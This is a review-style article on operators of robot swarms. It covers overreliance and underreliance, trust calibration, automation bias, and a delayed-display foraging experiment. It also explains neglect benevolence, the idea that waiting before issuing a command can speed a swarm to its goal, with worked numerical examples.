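# Overreliance and mistaken expectations among operators of robot swarms

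## Robot swarms, their operators and the ways reliance goes wrong

A robot swarm is a group of many robots in which each robot reacts to its own state and to the robots near it, and the group's behaviour arises from those reactions. Engineers hope to use swarms for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, surveillance and other work spread over large areas. A human operator supervises the swarm, usually from a computer some distance away, gives it commands, and accepts or rejects the system's recommendations. The operator can err by following the system when it is wrong or by rejecting its recommendations when it is right. Researchers first studied both failures in aircraft, ships and factories. Swarm operators face an added difficulty because no one specifies the group's behaviour in advance, so they may have a poor idea of what the swarm can do and how long it will take.

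A multi-robot team differs from a swarm, though the two are often called by the same name. Its robots have explicit goals and follow plans made by themselves or by a central planner. The word "swarm" has also broadened. *The road forward with swarm systems* (Abbass and Mostaghim, 2025) defines it as a "self-synchronized, efficient, effective team of agents" and includes groups under central control, such as the drones in a light show. The older, narrower sense is more useful for understanding operators' problems, because many of them start with the local rules the robots follow.

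### How local rules move a group

Flocking is the usual example of group behaviour that arises from rules for individuals. Craig Reynolds, who wanted to animate birds for computer graphics, gave each simulated bird three rules about its neighbours: avoid colliding with them, match their velocity, and stay near their centre. In their survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) count this among the first algorithms that could make a swarm of robots flock.

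Agreement on a heading needs even less. Let every robot repeatedly replace its heading with the average of its own heading and those of its neighbours:

θᵢ(t+1) = (1/|Nᵢ|) · Σ θⱼ(t), summed over all j in Nᵢ

Here θᵢ is the heading of robot i, and Nᵢ is the set of robot i and the robots it can sense. For example, three robots are in a row, and the end robots sense only the middle one. The three start with headings of 0, 30 and 90 degrees. After one step their headings are 15, 40 and 60 degrees, and after two steps they are 27.5, about 38 and 50 degrees. The gap between the end robots halves at each step, and the group settles near 39 degrees, a heading none of them started with, whereas someone who looked only at the first robot after one step would guess 15.

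Small changes in such rules can change the whole pattern. In a model of animal groups by Iain Couzin and colleagues, which Kolling and colleagues describe, each individual moves away from others within one radius, aligns with those within a second and approaches those within a third. Depending on the radii, the group mills about loosely, circles in a ring, or travels in parallel, more or less tightly. The pattern also depends on the starting positions, so the same radii can produce different patterns.

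### Steering the group and reading its state

The operator of a swarm seldom tells a particular robot where to go. Kolling and colleagues sort the available commands into four kinds. The operator can switch the algorithm that the robots run, for instance from spreading out to gathering; change a parameter, such as the distance robots keep from one another; alter the surroundings, usually by placing virtual beacons or pheromones that nearby robots sense; or control a few leaders whose motion spreads through the rest. Each command changes the conditions under which the robots react to each other, and the group's motion follows from those reactions. Li (2019), in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, points out that this indirectness makes the operator wait longer to see any effect. In one foraging task, untrained operators did better when they switched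 behaviours directly than when they placed beacons that triggered the same behaviours.

Ten robots working independently need about ten times as much of an operator's attention as one, but a swarm that manages its own spacing and collision avoidance can take a single command whatever its size. The operator loses some of this saving in attention as soon as they have to split the swarm and manage the parts.

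Working out the state of the whole swarm is harder. The link to a remote swarm often has low bandwidth and long delays, and reports from different robots arrive at different times. The swarm may also split into groups that lose contact with each other. Even a complete map of the robots' positions would not explain their motion. Abbass and Mostaghim compare the problem to seeing the number 20 and having to say which numbers produced it, when four and five are only one of endlessly many possibilities.

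More data does not necessarily help operators. In an experiment that Kolling and colleagues review, operators who saw only the swarm's centre and average orientation performed about as well as those who saw every robot's position. Operators seem to lack a sense of how the swarm will develop. In another of the reviewed experiments, participants had to judge whether a dispersing or a gathering algorithm would cover more of a map with obstacles. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first, when guessing would give 50%, and about 80% after 50 trials. So people can learn this, at least in a simple simulation with two options. Until they do, they have an expectation mismatch, a gap between how they expect the swarm to behave and how it behaves. Part of the mismatch concerns timing, because waiting before the next command can improve a swarm's performance, a property researchers call neglect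 benevolence.

### From a sensor reading to a decision

Suppose forty small aircraft are searching a coastline for a leaking container, and the system recommends moving the whole group to an inlet in the north because three of them detected a chemical trace. The detection may be wrong if a sensor misfires, or if an aircraft misjudges its position and reports a real trace in the wrong place. The aircraft pass their readings to their neighbours, and the swarm combines them into an estimate. If the group has split, that estimate leaves out whatever the detached part found. The estimate then travels over a slow link, so it may be some minutes out of date. Next, software compares the possible moves and picks the inlet. Even with good data, it can choose badly because its model of the wind is wrong, or because it maximises the area searched while the operator cares most about a village to the south.

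The operator sees only the end of this chain. The screen may show the reasons for the move, its uncertainty and its expected result, or it may show only an arrow pointing north. How much it shows is called transparency. The operator can misread the screen, run out of time to check it, or know something that the robots cannot sense. The swarm also takes time to turn, so even after a correct decision, an operator who expected it to turn at once may mistake the slow start for a fault and override the plan, that is, reverse or replace it.

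The level of autonomy is how much of this chain runs without the operator. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish the freedom that designers give a swarm from its capacity to do the task. Too much freedom for the swarm's capacity lowers performance because it ignores the swarm's limits, while too little means the swarm does less than it could. On this view, a designer can build bad reliance into a system before any operator uses it.

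### Trust, reliance and the loop between them

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Li adopts this definition, as do Hussein and Abbass. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it. An operator may trust a route planner but steer by hand because there is no time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it running because five other things need attention. People who trust themselves more than the system also lean towards manual control. Researchers usually measure trust by asking for ratings and reliance by logging what people do, so a high trust rating is not by itself evidence that anyone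 relied on the system too much.

Overreliance means failing to reject or correct a system's output when the operator should have. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting, overriding or ignoring the system when following it would have been better. Some paper-mill operators, for example, rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley call these failures "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation*, and much of the literature follows them.

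Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the system can do in a given situation. In laboratory studies that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller lowered people's trust in that controller but not in similar, independent ones, which is good calibration on a small scale. An operator who concluded from one bad sensor that the whole swarm was useless would be poorly calibrated, as would an operator who didn't notice the fault.

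Trust and use also affect each other, in a process Lee and See draw as a loop. The operator observes the system, forms beliefs about it, trusts it more or less, and decides whether to use it. That decision then determines much of what the operator sees next. Someone who starts out distrustful leaves the system off, sees little of what it can do, and has no reason to change their mind. A more trusting operator uses it, watches it succeed, checks it less often, and may miss the occasional fault, so their trust keeps growing when it shouldn't. Two people with almost the same first impression can therefore end up with one automating everything and the other doing everything manually.

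Trust also changes with a delay. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes the change fairly well. In its simplest form it is

dT/dt = (P − T)/τ

where T is trust, P is the level that present performance would justify, and τ is a time constant. After a sudden fault trust falls fastest at first and then ever more slowly, closing about 63% of the gap in one period τ. A time-series model of this type accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on the automation in a process-control study. With a swarm the delays add up, as Li argues, since the group responds late, the display may lag, and the operator needs time to take it all in. By the time trust has caught up, it may fit a state that the swarm has already left.

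The loop may correct wrong refusals of recommendations more slowly than wrong acceptances, because an operator who accepts a recommendation has a chance of seeing the result. Lee and See note that an operator can watch information-gathering automation without relying on it, but can watch automation that carries out actions only when it is switched on. A refused recommendation seems closer to the second case. An operator who keeps the aircraft in the south never finds out what the aircraft would have found in the north, unless someone checks later.

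### Wrong advice and missing advice

Overreliance takes two forms that are easily confused. Automation bias is the tendency to act on a system's advice instead of weighing the evidence oneself. Complacency is a failure to watch the system closely enough. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguished the two by the kind of failure that exposes each, looking at the first failure after a run of correct performance. Automation bias shows when the system gives incorrect advice, and complacency shows when the system fails to give advice it should have given.

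In the coastline example, an operator who sends the aircraft north on a false reading, despite contrary evidence on the screen, shows automation bias. Failing to notice that the swarm has split in two because no alert appeared is complacency. Hussein and Abbass cite a study that looks more like automation bias, in which people in emergency evacuation scenarios followed a robot's directions even when it led them to the exit by a roundabout route.

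According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that tries to explain both problems in terms of attention, complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had to monitor highly reliable automation alongside other work were poor at detecting its failures, while people who had only to monitor detected almost all of them. The result held when researchers repeated the work with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so neither inexperience nor an unrealistic number of faults seems to explain it. Many participants in swarm studies are novices, but the results with pilots suggest that practice on the job may not cure the problem.

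An operator who misses a failure may still have been monitoring sensibly. Checking takes time, and if faults are rare, a person with other duties may do well to check only occasionally, as Lee and See mention. It is therefore hard to tell from a single missed fault whether the operator was watching too little.

### Four outcomes of a recommendation

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the operator accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

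| | The operator accepts | The operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **The recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The acceptance rate counts correct and mistaken acceptances together. For example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two operators each accept 90. The first accepts exactly the 90 right ones and makes no mistakes. The second accepts nine in ten regardless of whether they are right, which comes to 81 right ones and 9 wrong ones. The second operator therefore also rejects 9 right ones, making 18 mistakes in total.

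Accepting everything can even be sensible. If the second operator cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, accepting all 100 would cut the errors from 18 to 10. Lee and See likewise allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate although some outcomes will be bad. The costs then decide. Let p be the probability that a recommendation is right, and suppose the operator has no other information. Accepting is the better bet as long as

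p × (cost of refusing a right one) > (1 − p) × (cost of accepting a wrong one)

If the system is right with probability p = 0.9, accepting its recommendation is better than refusing it until a wrong acceptance does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Accepting is probably better for a detour along a beach, but almost certainly not for a weapon. The operator also does not know p and has to go by perceived reliability, which is how often they believe the system is right and may be very inaccurate.

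So it is more telling to compare how often people accept wrong recommendations with how often they accept right ones. Experimenters can count both in a simulator because they planted the errors. Outside a simulator, it may be some time before anyone knows which recommendations were wrong. Even then, the counts record only outcomes, and accepting a wrong recommendation was a poor decision only if the operator had some way of knowing it was wrong.

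### One pilot and many drones

Current systems divide decisions between the operator and the software in different ways. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a headset display in which one pilot supervises 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature three-dimensional city. A planning algorithm coordinates the drones, so they are more a multi-robot team than a swarm in the narrow sense. The system flies the inspection routes without needing the pilot's approval and raises alerts about problems such as a lost position signal or a possible collision. The pilot can reroute a drone or fly one by hand, so overreliance here would mean leaving a bad route unchanged.

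Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, flew seven-minute missions with each fleet size. Their average score on questions about the state of the drones fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, while their workload ratings rose from 4.17 to 6.33 on a ten-point scale. With fifteen drones, several pilots left most of the flying to the autopilot and waited for alerts; one advised, "just let it go; it will be easier that way." Complacency might be expected when busy people watch a mostly dependable system, but Xu and colleagues measured awareness, workload and inspection progress, not how often pilots left mistakes uncorrected. Six pilots are also too few to support firm conclusions.

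*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of the company MSBAI, describes a system that does require human approval. Learned models propose and rank actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated method, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, confirms them. A person sets the goals and constraints, approves consequential actions and can override the system. The company reports that the system coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, which is the team size and not the number of aircraft per supervisor. The checks should stop many bad proposals before anyone sees them, but the person may then approve a long run of sound ones. Wickens and colleagues examined the first failure after a run like this.

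## A foraging swarm with a delayed display

A slow link to a distant swarm delays the operator's commands as well as the robots' reports. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues describe their 2012 paper, *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, as the first study of such delays in human control of swarms. They used it to explore neglect benevolence, which was a new idea at the time.

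The 21 participants had ten minutes of training. Each then guided 40 simulated wheeled robots around an open field 100 metres square to search for 40 coloured targets. A worksheet listed roughly how many targets to expect in each of six regions, but the screen did not show the regions' boundaries. A robot could sense a target up to four metres away. A target counted as found only when at least six robots sensed it at once, so participants had to bring the swarm to the right place and keep it together.

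Operators had three commands. "Stop" halted the robots, and "heading" sent one direction of travel to the whole swarm. "Apply constraints" switched on a spacing rule: robots less than 1.5 metres apart moved away from each other, and robots more than 3 metres from their neighbours moved closer. The constraints helped to stop the swarm from splitting, but Walker and colleagues did not leave them on all the time because they interfered with how robots estimated each other's headings. Each robot estimated its neighbours' headings from changes in their positions, so its estimate was wrong when a neighbour moved sideways to correct its spacing.

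### How a heading command scatters the robots

Real robots often measure their heading inaccurately. To imitate this, Walker and colleagues added a random error to each robot's commanded heading. The errors had a standard deviation of 80 degrees, or about 68 if the figure they give is a variance, so the robots set off in very different directions right after a command. Every two seconds, each robot averaged its heading with its neighbours', until the connected robots moved the same way.

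Suppose four robots, A to D, are in a row, and each senses only the robots next to it. The operator commands a heading of 90 degrees, due east. The robots misread it by +60, −20, +40 and −40 degrees, and then start averaging. Rounded to the nearest degree, their headings are:

| Time after the command arrives | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 150 | 70 | 130 | 50 |
| 2 seconds | 110 | 117 | 83 | 90 |
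| 4 seconds | 113 | 103 | 97 | 87 |
| 6 seconds | 108 | 104 | 96 | 92 |
| 20 seconds | 101 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Most of the disagreement disappears in the first round, but the rest takes much longer. Robot A turns slightly the wrong way between the second and fourth seconds, so an operator watching only that robot might think something had gone wrong. If all four robots could sense each other, they would agree after a single round.

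The robots settle on 100 degrees, not 90, because their errors do not quite cancel out. Waiting removes the scatter but not this bias, so the operator has to send another command to correct it. Suppose the operator asks for 80 degrees. If each robot makes the same error as before, the new headings are 140, 60, 120 and 40 degrees. The average is now 90, as the operator wanted, but the robots are as far from agreement as they were at the start and have to start averaging again.

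Meanwhile the robots are moving at half a metre per second. If A and B started side by side and kept their first headings, which are 80 degrees apart, they would leave each other's sensing range in about six seconds and could no longer average with each other. Commands sent in quick succession can therefore break up the swarm, and a small fragment is likely to settle on a worse heading than the whole swarm would. If the errors are independent, the average error is typically 11 to 13 degrees for 40 connected robots and 30 to 36 degrees for a group of five.

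An operator who sees the robots going the wrong way therefore has to judge whether they are still settling or have settled on the wrong heading. Sending a new command while they are still settling is a form of underreliance, because the swarm would have corrected itself. Leaving them on the wrong heading once they have settled is overreliance.

### Ten seconds each way

Each participant completed three missions on different maps, in random order. One mission had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took 10 seconds to reach the screen, so participants saw the first response to a command 20 seconds after sending it. The third had the same delays and a predictive display.

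If participants waited to see a response before sending the next command, the delay gave the swarm time to settle. The two commands then reached the robots 20 seconds apart, which allowed ten rounds of averaging. In the example, ten rounds are enough to bring the four robots within two degrees of each other.

The predictive display drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot, showing where the robot would be 20 seconds later if it kept its speed and heading. Since the picture was ten seconds old, the shadow showed a position ten seconds in the future. The prediction never went past the moment when a new command would take effect. Three seconds after sending a command, for instance, a participant saw where the robots would be seven seconds later, when the command arrived.

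A straight line from each robot cannot show the robots' headings converging. The headings are most scattered when the robots first appear on the screen with their new headings, so the shadows fan out. In the example, the shadows of A and D would be about 15 metres apart at the end, although by then the robots would have been averaging their headings for ten seconds and those headings would be within ten degrees of each other. Kolling and colleagues later wrote that the display took account of the swarm's dynamics, but the original description mentions only each robot's heading and speed. The display could correct a participant's idea of where the swarm was, but it could also make a settling swarm look as if it was about to disperse.

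### Better connected, with fewer targets

The averages for the three conditions were as follows.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered, m² per second | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

To measure connectivity, Walker and colleagues treated the swarm as a network, with a link between robots that were neighbours, and took the second eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix. The Laplacian is L = D − A, where D lists how many neighbours each robot has and A records which robots are linked. The second-smallest eigenvalue can also be written as

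λ₂ = min [ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ xᵢ² ]

Each robot i has a number xᵢ, and the numbers must add up to zero without all being zero. The top sum is over all linked pairs and the bottom sum is over all robots. λ₂ is the smallest value the ratio can take. If the swarm has split in two, all the robots in one part can share a positive number and all those in the other a negative number. No link then joins different numbers, so λ₂ is zero. For four robots, λ₂ is about 0.59 if they are linked in a row and 4 if each is linked to all the others. A higher λ₂ also broadly means that the robots agree on a heading sooner.

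Averages near 0.1 are low for 40 robots, so the swarms were loosely connected in every condition. Still, connectivity was significantly higher with the delay, by about a third (p < .001). Participants also sent over a third fewer heading commands with the delay (p = .028). Walker and colleagues conclude that the delay made people wait to see what a command had done, which gave the robots longer to settle. They report that the drop in commands with the predictive display was also significant, although its p-value of .052 is slightly above the usual threshold of .05.

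With the delay, participants nevertheless found about three fewer targets per mission (p = .021) and covered a third less of the target-rich area per second (p = .007), most likely because they were steering by old positions. A moving swarm was five metres past the place where the screen showed it, and it had gone another five by the time a command arrived. That is more than twice the range of a robot's target sensor, so even a well-connected swarm could overshoot the targets.

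Much shorter delays impair performance even with a single robot. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who drove a mobile robot by remote control slowed down and became less accurate as the delay grew, and both effects first became significant between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Participants in the swarm experiment couldn't slow their robots, which had only one speed, but they could stop the swarm or send fewer commands.

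The results only partly support neglect benevolence. Waiting seems to have kept the swarm better connected, but the participants who faced no delay sent the most commands and found the most targets. Kolling and colleagues summarise the work as showing that operators who commanded frequently performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust, but the results above don't show this for targets. The delay changed both how long participants waited and how well they knew the swarm's position, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of waiting. A cleaner test would give everyone an up-to-date display and vary only the minimum time between commands.

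### How much the predictive display restored

With the predictive display, participants found 18.86 targets, one fewer than with no delay. Neither this difference (p = .467) nor the difference in area covered (p = .196) was significant. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display "removes this impediment". In a companion paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) say more cautiously that the display "helped to remove" the effects of the delay.

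The cautious version is better. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never evidence for it. With 21 participants, a real loss could easily go undetected. If the p-value came from an ordinary t-test, the implied 95% confidence interval runs from almost two targets more than with no delay to almost four fewer. Without the display, the delay reduced performance by 3.15 targets, so the data are compatible both with a display that restored performance completely and with one that had no effect.

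To claim full recovery, the researchers would have needed an equivalence test, which Lakens (2017) describes in *Equivalence Tests*. They would choose the largest loss that would not matter, perhaps one target, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. This interval would be too wide to rule out a larger loss.

Walker and colleagues also don't report a direct comparison between the two delayed conditions, which would show whether the display helped at all. On average, participants found about two more targets with the display and covered more ground, which suggests that it did help. They sent only about one more heading command per mission, so if the improvement is real, it probably came from better-aimed commands.

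### Early and late constraints

Walker and colleagues also sorted the missions into three equal groups by how often participants followed a heading command with "apply constraints". In the top group, they did so after at least 78% of heading commands, and in the bottom group after no more than 45%.

Frequent use of the constraints kept the swarm better connected (p = .043), but the swarm's heading was further from the one the participant wanted (p = .011). In the bottom group, 74% of heading commands ended in agreement among the robots, significantly more than in the others, but the swarm covered less ground with the six sensors needed to find a target (p = .040). This trade-off is expected when the robots' spacing movements disturb their estimates of each other's headings. Some participants accepted a less accurate course to keep the robots together, while others let the robots agree on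 a heading first and risked losing some of them.

The groups did not differ significantly in targets found. The companion paper calls the two strategies "equally successful", again treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality. Participants also chose how to use the constraints, and more skilful people may have preferred one approach. Still, these results do not suggest that everyone should have waited longer before applying the constraints.

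The delay had made participants wait longer with headings, but it did not do so with constraints. When they applied constraints in the delayed missions, they did so more than 20 seconds after the heading command only 27% of the time, or 30% with the predictive display. So they usually acted before they could see how the robots had responded. They may have been impatient, or they may have learned that a new heading scatters the swarm and acted early to prevent it, and the command log can't be used to tell which.

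### From commands to expectations

Walker and colleagues recorded what participants did, but did not ask how long they thought the robots would take to agree. The experiment therefore does not show that people interrupt a swarm because they expect it to settle faster than it does. Someone who sends 28 heading commands may have that mistaken expectation, or may understand the swarm well and prefer close control over its position, even if it becomes less cohesive. That preference would have been reasonable in the missions with no delay, where participants sent the most commands.

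The longer waits under delay do not show that participants understood the swarm either. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) reports that most operators of a remote manipulator spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy when a delay was added. A manipulator has no neighbours to coordinate with, so its operators were waiting only for feedback. The swarm participants may also have been waiting only for feedback, which happened to give the robots time to settle.

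People do notice when a swarm is slow. In a demonstration described in *Fluidic Body* (2026), physical robots followed the movements of a user's hand, and delay was the most common complaint. Nobody complained of delay when using the same controller in virtual reality. The radio link to the physical robots allowed only ten commands a second, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before they could move. But a user can find a swarm annoyingly slow and still predict correctly how long it will take.

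*Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016) provides somewhat better evidence that inexperienced operators act too soon. Participants tried to gather 25 simulated robots into one cluster in an arena divided by walls. The robots gathered by themselves but could not reliably get past the walls, and most participants could see only through the sensors of one robot at a time. Untrained participants with this restricted view waited an average of 3.4 or 5.6 seconds before their first action, depending on whether they had already done a trial with a full view. Three people with an hour's training waited 11.5 seconds, and three experts waited 43.

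The experts also did much better. They gathered between 76% and 99% of the robots, while the untrained participants with the restricted view did statistically no better than a program issuing random commands. This fits the idea that people learn to leave a swarm alone at first. But the experts came from the team that developed the system and differed from the novices in many other ways, such as how much they used the sensors. Untrained participants who could see the whole arena waited 11.5 seconds, as long as the trained ones, and gathered 90% of the robots. How long people wait depends on what they can see as well as on what they know about swarms.

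Researchers could test this directly by asking operators, before each command, when they expect the robots to agree and on what heading, then comparing the answers with what happens. If operators consistently expected agreement too soon, and those who expected it soonest interrupted most often, impatience would be a good explanation. To learn whether the interruptions did any harm, the researchers would also need to know the best moment for the next command. Kolling and colleagues report that others have since worked out how to calculate this for some swarms.

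## Choosing the moment to give a swarm a new command

Suppose a swarm is forming a circle when its operator decides that it should form a line. Waiting a few seconds before sending the command may help, because the robots are already moving and may soon be better placed to start on the line. The 2012 foraging experiment explored this effect under the name neglect benevolence but could not isolate it. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues then defined it formally and worked out how to calculate the best moment for a command.

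### When waiting pays

Say the operator waits s seconds before sending the command, and let x(s) be the swarm's state at that moment. The total time to reach the new goal is

T(s) = s + R(x(s))

where R is the time the swarm still needs once it has the command. A state is neglect benevolent if some wait gives a smaller total than no wait at all. According to Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, a talk by one of the researchers behind the 2014 paper, a system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. From all its other states, waiting may be a waste of time. The definition also works for other measures of performance, such as how many robots arrive.

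The formula implies that waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as each extra second reduces R by more than a second.

Neglect tolerance, a similar-sounding term, is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. The usual assumption is that a neglected robot performs worse over time. If a robot needs 10 seconds of attention and can then work alone for 50, an operator has time for five others before returning to it, so one person could look after six at most. Neglect tolerance therefore limits how long an operator can stay away. A swarm can also have neglect benevolence, which can make it better to stay away for a while. When a swarm has both properties, a short wait helps but a long one does harm.

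### A slow error and a fast one

A constructed example shows how much time an operator can save by waiting to give a new command. Two numbers describe how far a swarm is from its new goal: a slow error, which shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second, and a fast error, which shrinks at a rate of 1 per second. Both are zero at the new goal, (0, 0). The swarm starts at (1, 0), with a slow error of 1 and no fast error, and is heading for its old goal at (−1, 1). It has arrived when it is within 0.01 of the new goal.

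If the operator sends the command at once, the slow error falls as e^(−0.1t) and reaches 0.01 after 10 × ln 100 ≈ 46 seconds.

If the operator waits, the swarm continues towards the old goal, and after t seconds its errors are

slow error = −1 + 2e^(−0.1t)

fast error = 1 − e^(−t)

The slow error moves from 1 toward −1 and crosses zero after 10 × ln 2 seconds, or about 6.9. By then the fast error has grown to 0.999. If the operator gives the new command then, the swarm has only the fast error to remove, which takes another 4.6 seconds. The total is about 11.5 seconds, a quarter of the time the immediate command takes.

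| Wait before the command (seconds) | Total time to the new goal (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 46.1 |
| 5 | 35.6 |
| 6 | 28.8 |
| 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 42.7 |
| 11 | 46.1 |
| 20 | 62.9 |

After 11 seconds, the operator no longer gains anything from having waited. The best moment is also easy to miss, since sending the command half a second too early or too late doubles the total time to about 23 seconds. Timing matters less when the swarm doesn't have to arrive as exactly. With a tolerance of 0.1 instead of 0.01, sending the command a second early would add no time, and sending it a second late would add little more than a second.

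### What the proof covers

The example is a stable linear time-invariant system, which means that the errors change at rates proportional to their size, the rules stay the same over time, and the errors die out if nobody interferes. Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, which Sycara describes as all stable linear time-invariant systems.

A short argument makes the result plausible. Running the swarm's motion towards the old goal backwards from the new goal, for long enough, gives a starting state from which the swarm will pass exactly through the new goal on its way to the old one. An operator who sends the new command as the swarm passes through the new goal has nothing left to correct. If the operator had sent the command at the start, the swarm's distance from the new goal at that moment would still be about the distance between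 the two goals.

The argument depends on a convenient starting state, which a real mission may not begin in. If the old goal in the example were at (2, 1), the slow error would grow during the wait, and the operator should send the command immediately. So the proof does not support a general rule that operators should wait.

In swarms that work by averaging, some errors shrink faster than others. To make a formation, each robot can subtract its assigned place in the shape from its actual position and average the result with its neighbours' results. When all the results agree, the swarm has the right shape. For four robots in a row that do this continuously, three patterns of error shrink at rates of about 0.59, 2 and 3.41, the nonzero eigenvalues of the Laplacian matrix described earlier. In the fastest pattern, neighbours err in opposite directions and can correct the error between themselves.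 In the slowest, the error changes gradually from one end of the row to the other, and the correction has to pass through every robot.

Sycara shows a simulation of a formation change in which a command after 10 seconds came too early and the best time to send it was after 20.6 seconds. Operators can meet some deadlines only by waiting. In the constructed example, an operator who sends the command at once cannot get the swarm in place within 20 seconds.

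In another of Sycara's examples, the swarm split after an immediate command and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them reached it after a delayed command. The linear proof does not directly cover this case if the robots influence each other only within a certain range, because the system's rules then change as robots lose contact. Waiting can still matter a great deal in such a swarm, but finding out how long to wait requires simulating it.

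The calculation is demanding even for linear systems. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) explains that the method has to work out how long the swarm would take to settle after commands given at different times. This requires a good model of the swarm and current knowledge of its state, which a slow link may not provide. The survey suggests a rougher estimate based on the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are heading in the desired direction, and how well they are holding together. These are easier to obtain, but the last two can be poor guides. A swarm moving steadily towards its old goal in a tight group may still be some seconds away from the best moment to redirect it.

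### How well people time a command

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people can find the best moment themselves. A swarm was moving towards one formation, and the participant had to choose when to redirect it to another. The researchers could calculate the best moment and compare each person's timing with it.

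In *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms*, Li, Nam and colleagues report that people learned to approximate the best timing but almost always acted before it. This is better evidence of impatience than the 2012 experiment, because people's timing can be compared with a known optimum. It also fits an expectation mismatch, in which operators expect waiting to help less than it does.

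But acting early can be sensible when someone is unsure of the right moment. In the constructed example, a command three seconds early leads to a total of about 39.5 seconds, and one three seconds late to about 42.5. Someone who expected to miss by a few seconds either way would therefore do slightly better by aiming early. To separate this caution from impatience, researchers could use formation changes in which an early command adds more time than a late one and see whether people still act too soon.

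The participants' display was also hard to interpret. People recognise a group partly because its members move together, but Sycara points out that robots changing formation provide few such cues. Each robot heads for its own place, so their paths look tangled on the screen even when everything is going well. The researchers therefore added a display of the consensus variables, the quantities that should converge to the same value across the robots. With the averaging method above, these would be the robots' positions minus their assigned places. Plotted on a map, they would draw together as the formation took shape, even if the robots' actual paths looked tangled.

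Nagavalli and colleagues found that displays of this kind can improve performance. This fits the constructed example, where the operator has to notice when the slow error reaches zero. The robots' positions combine the slow and fast errors, so a display that separated them would make that moment much easier to see.

Practice with one swarm may not carry over to another, because the time a command takes to spread depends on rules the operator can't see. In a comparison Sycara presents, a command took 20 iterations to spread when robots recognised it as coming from a leader and passed it on, but 4,000 when they averaged with their neighbours without recognising a leader. An operator used to the first method would probably think a swarm using the second had ignored the command.

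### Advice that is hard to check

Because people struggle to estimate the best moment, Nagavalli and colleagues proposed in 2014 that software calculate it for them. A computer with a good model would not mistime the command by half a second. But the operator would come to depend on a calculation they cannot easily check, and a good plan can look bad at first.

In the constructed example, the swarm starts at a distance of 1 from the new goal. While the operator follows the advice to wait, the distance rises to about 1.08 and then falls back to 1. An immediate command would have halved it by then. Waiting leaves the swarm farther from the goal than an immediate command would until about 7.7 seconds, so an operator watching the distance would have good reason to think the advice was wrong. If they lose patience and send the command after five seconds, the swarm takes 35.6 seconds instead of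 11.5. Sending it early is underreliance, even though the operator acted on the evidence on the screen.

Wrong advice could look almost the same. Suppose the slow error shrinks at 0.08 per second, perhaps because the ground is soft, while the software assumes 0.1. The software recommends sending the command after 6.9 seconds, but the best moment is now 8.7 seconds, and the swarm takes about 41 seconds instead of 13. At the recommended moment, the swarm is about 1.01 from the goal rather than 1.00, a difference no operator would notice. Even this poor advice beats an immediate command, which would take 58 seconds. The operator might therefore do well to accept it, but cannot tell how much time it has wasted, even afterwards, unless someone runs a simulation.

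No one seems to have tested how people respond to timing advice that they can accept or refuse. The closest experiment is probably Li and colleagues' test of an aid for choosing behaviours. Participants guided ten simulated robots past obstacles by writing a list of behaviours, such as "flock east" or "rendezvous", with a duration for each. Eleven of the 21 participants could instead enter only the durations and let the software choose the behaviours. They still chose the times themselves, which is the task a timing aid would help with.

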